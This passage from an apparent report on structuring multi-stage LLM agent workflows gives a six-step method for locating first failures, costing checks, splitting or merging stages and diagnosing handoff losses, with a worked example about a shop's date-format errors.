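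1. Run the workflow on a sample of cases and record the first wrong step in each failed run, since later errors may just be consequences. In 60 runs, a step that fails 5% of the time would go wrong about 3 times, and one that fails 30% of the time about 18 times. The VAT study shows that this method can reveal where failures gather.
2. Measure what each check costs and how many errors it misses. Nearly free checks can follow every step, and the square-root rule gives a starting interval for expensive ones. The tests on GPT-6 Astra support the rule, though on a task that was unusually easy to check.
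3. Start with a few large stages. End each one at a strict check or just before expensive work. EvoML's results support checking at such points, but the evidence for starting with large stages is weak. The main reason to do so is that it avoids handoffs that may turn out to be unnecessary.
4. Split stages where failures gather, after trying better instructions. EvoML looks for the job with the most retries and adds the solution that eventually worked to its instructions. Across seven datasets, this raised the number of jobs that passed first time from 36 to 50 out of 63. ARTIC's results support splitting when a step combines several decisions. Splitting can't help if a single decision is too hard for the model.
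5. Merge stages where handoffs fail and a better handoff doesn't help. The evidence that handoffs lose information is good, but merging as a remedy is largely untested.
6. Compare the old and new divisions on fresh cases. The team chose the new boundaries to fix failures in the first sample, so results on that sample will probably look too good.

The fifth item requires diagnosis, because a stage can fail after a handoff for other reasons. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) separates three possible causes: the main agent had the information but didn't pass it on, the main agent never had it, or the receiving agent had it and still made a mistake. Only the first is a handoff failure. A simple test is to add the original input to the stage's prompt and change nothing else. If the stage then succeeds more often, the handoff was leaving something out.

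The shop might begin with one stage each for customers, orders and warranties. Suppose 15 of 25 failed runs first go wrong at step 8, where the model rewrites the dates. The shop could make that step its own stage and include the old record in the prompt, so that the model can use the comma in "1.250,00" as a clue to the date format. If the dates are still wrong for orders that contain no such clue, splitting or merging stages won't help.
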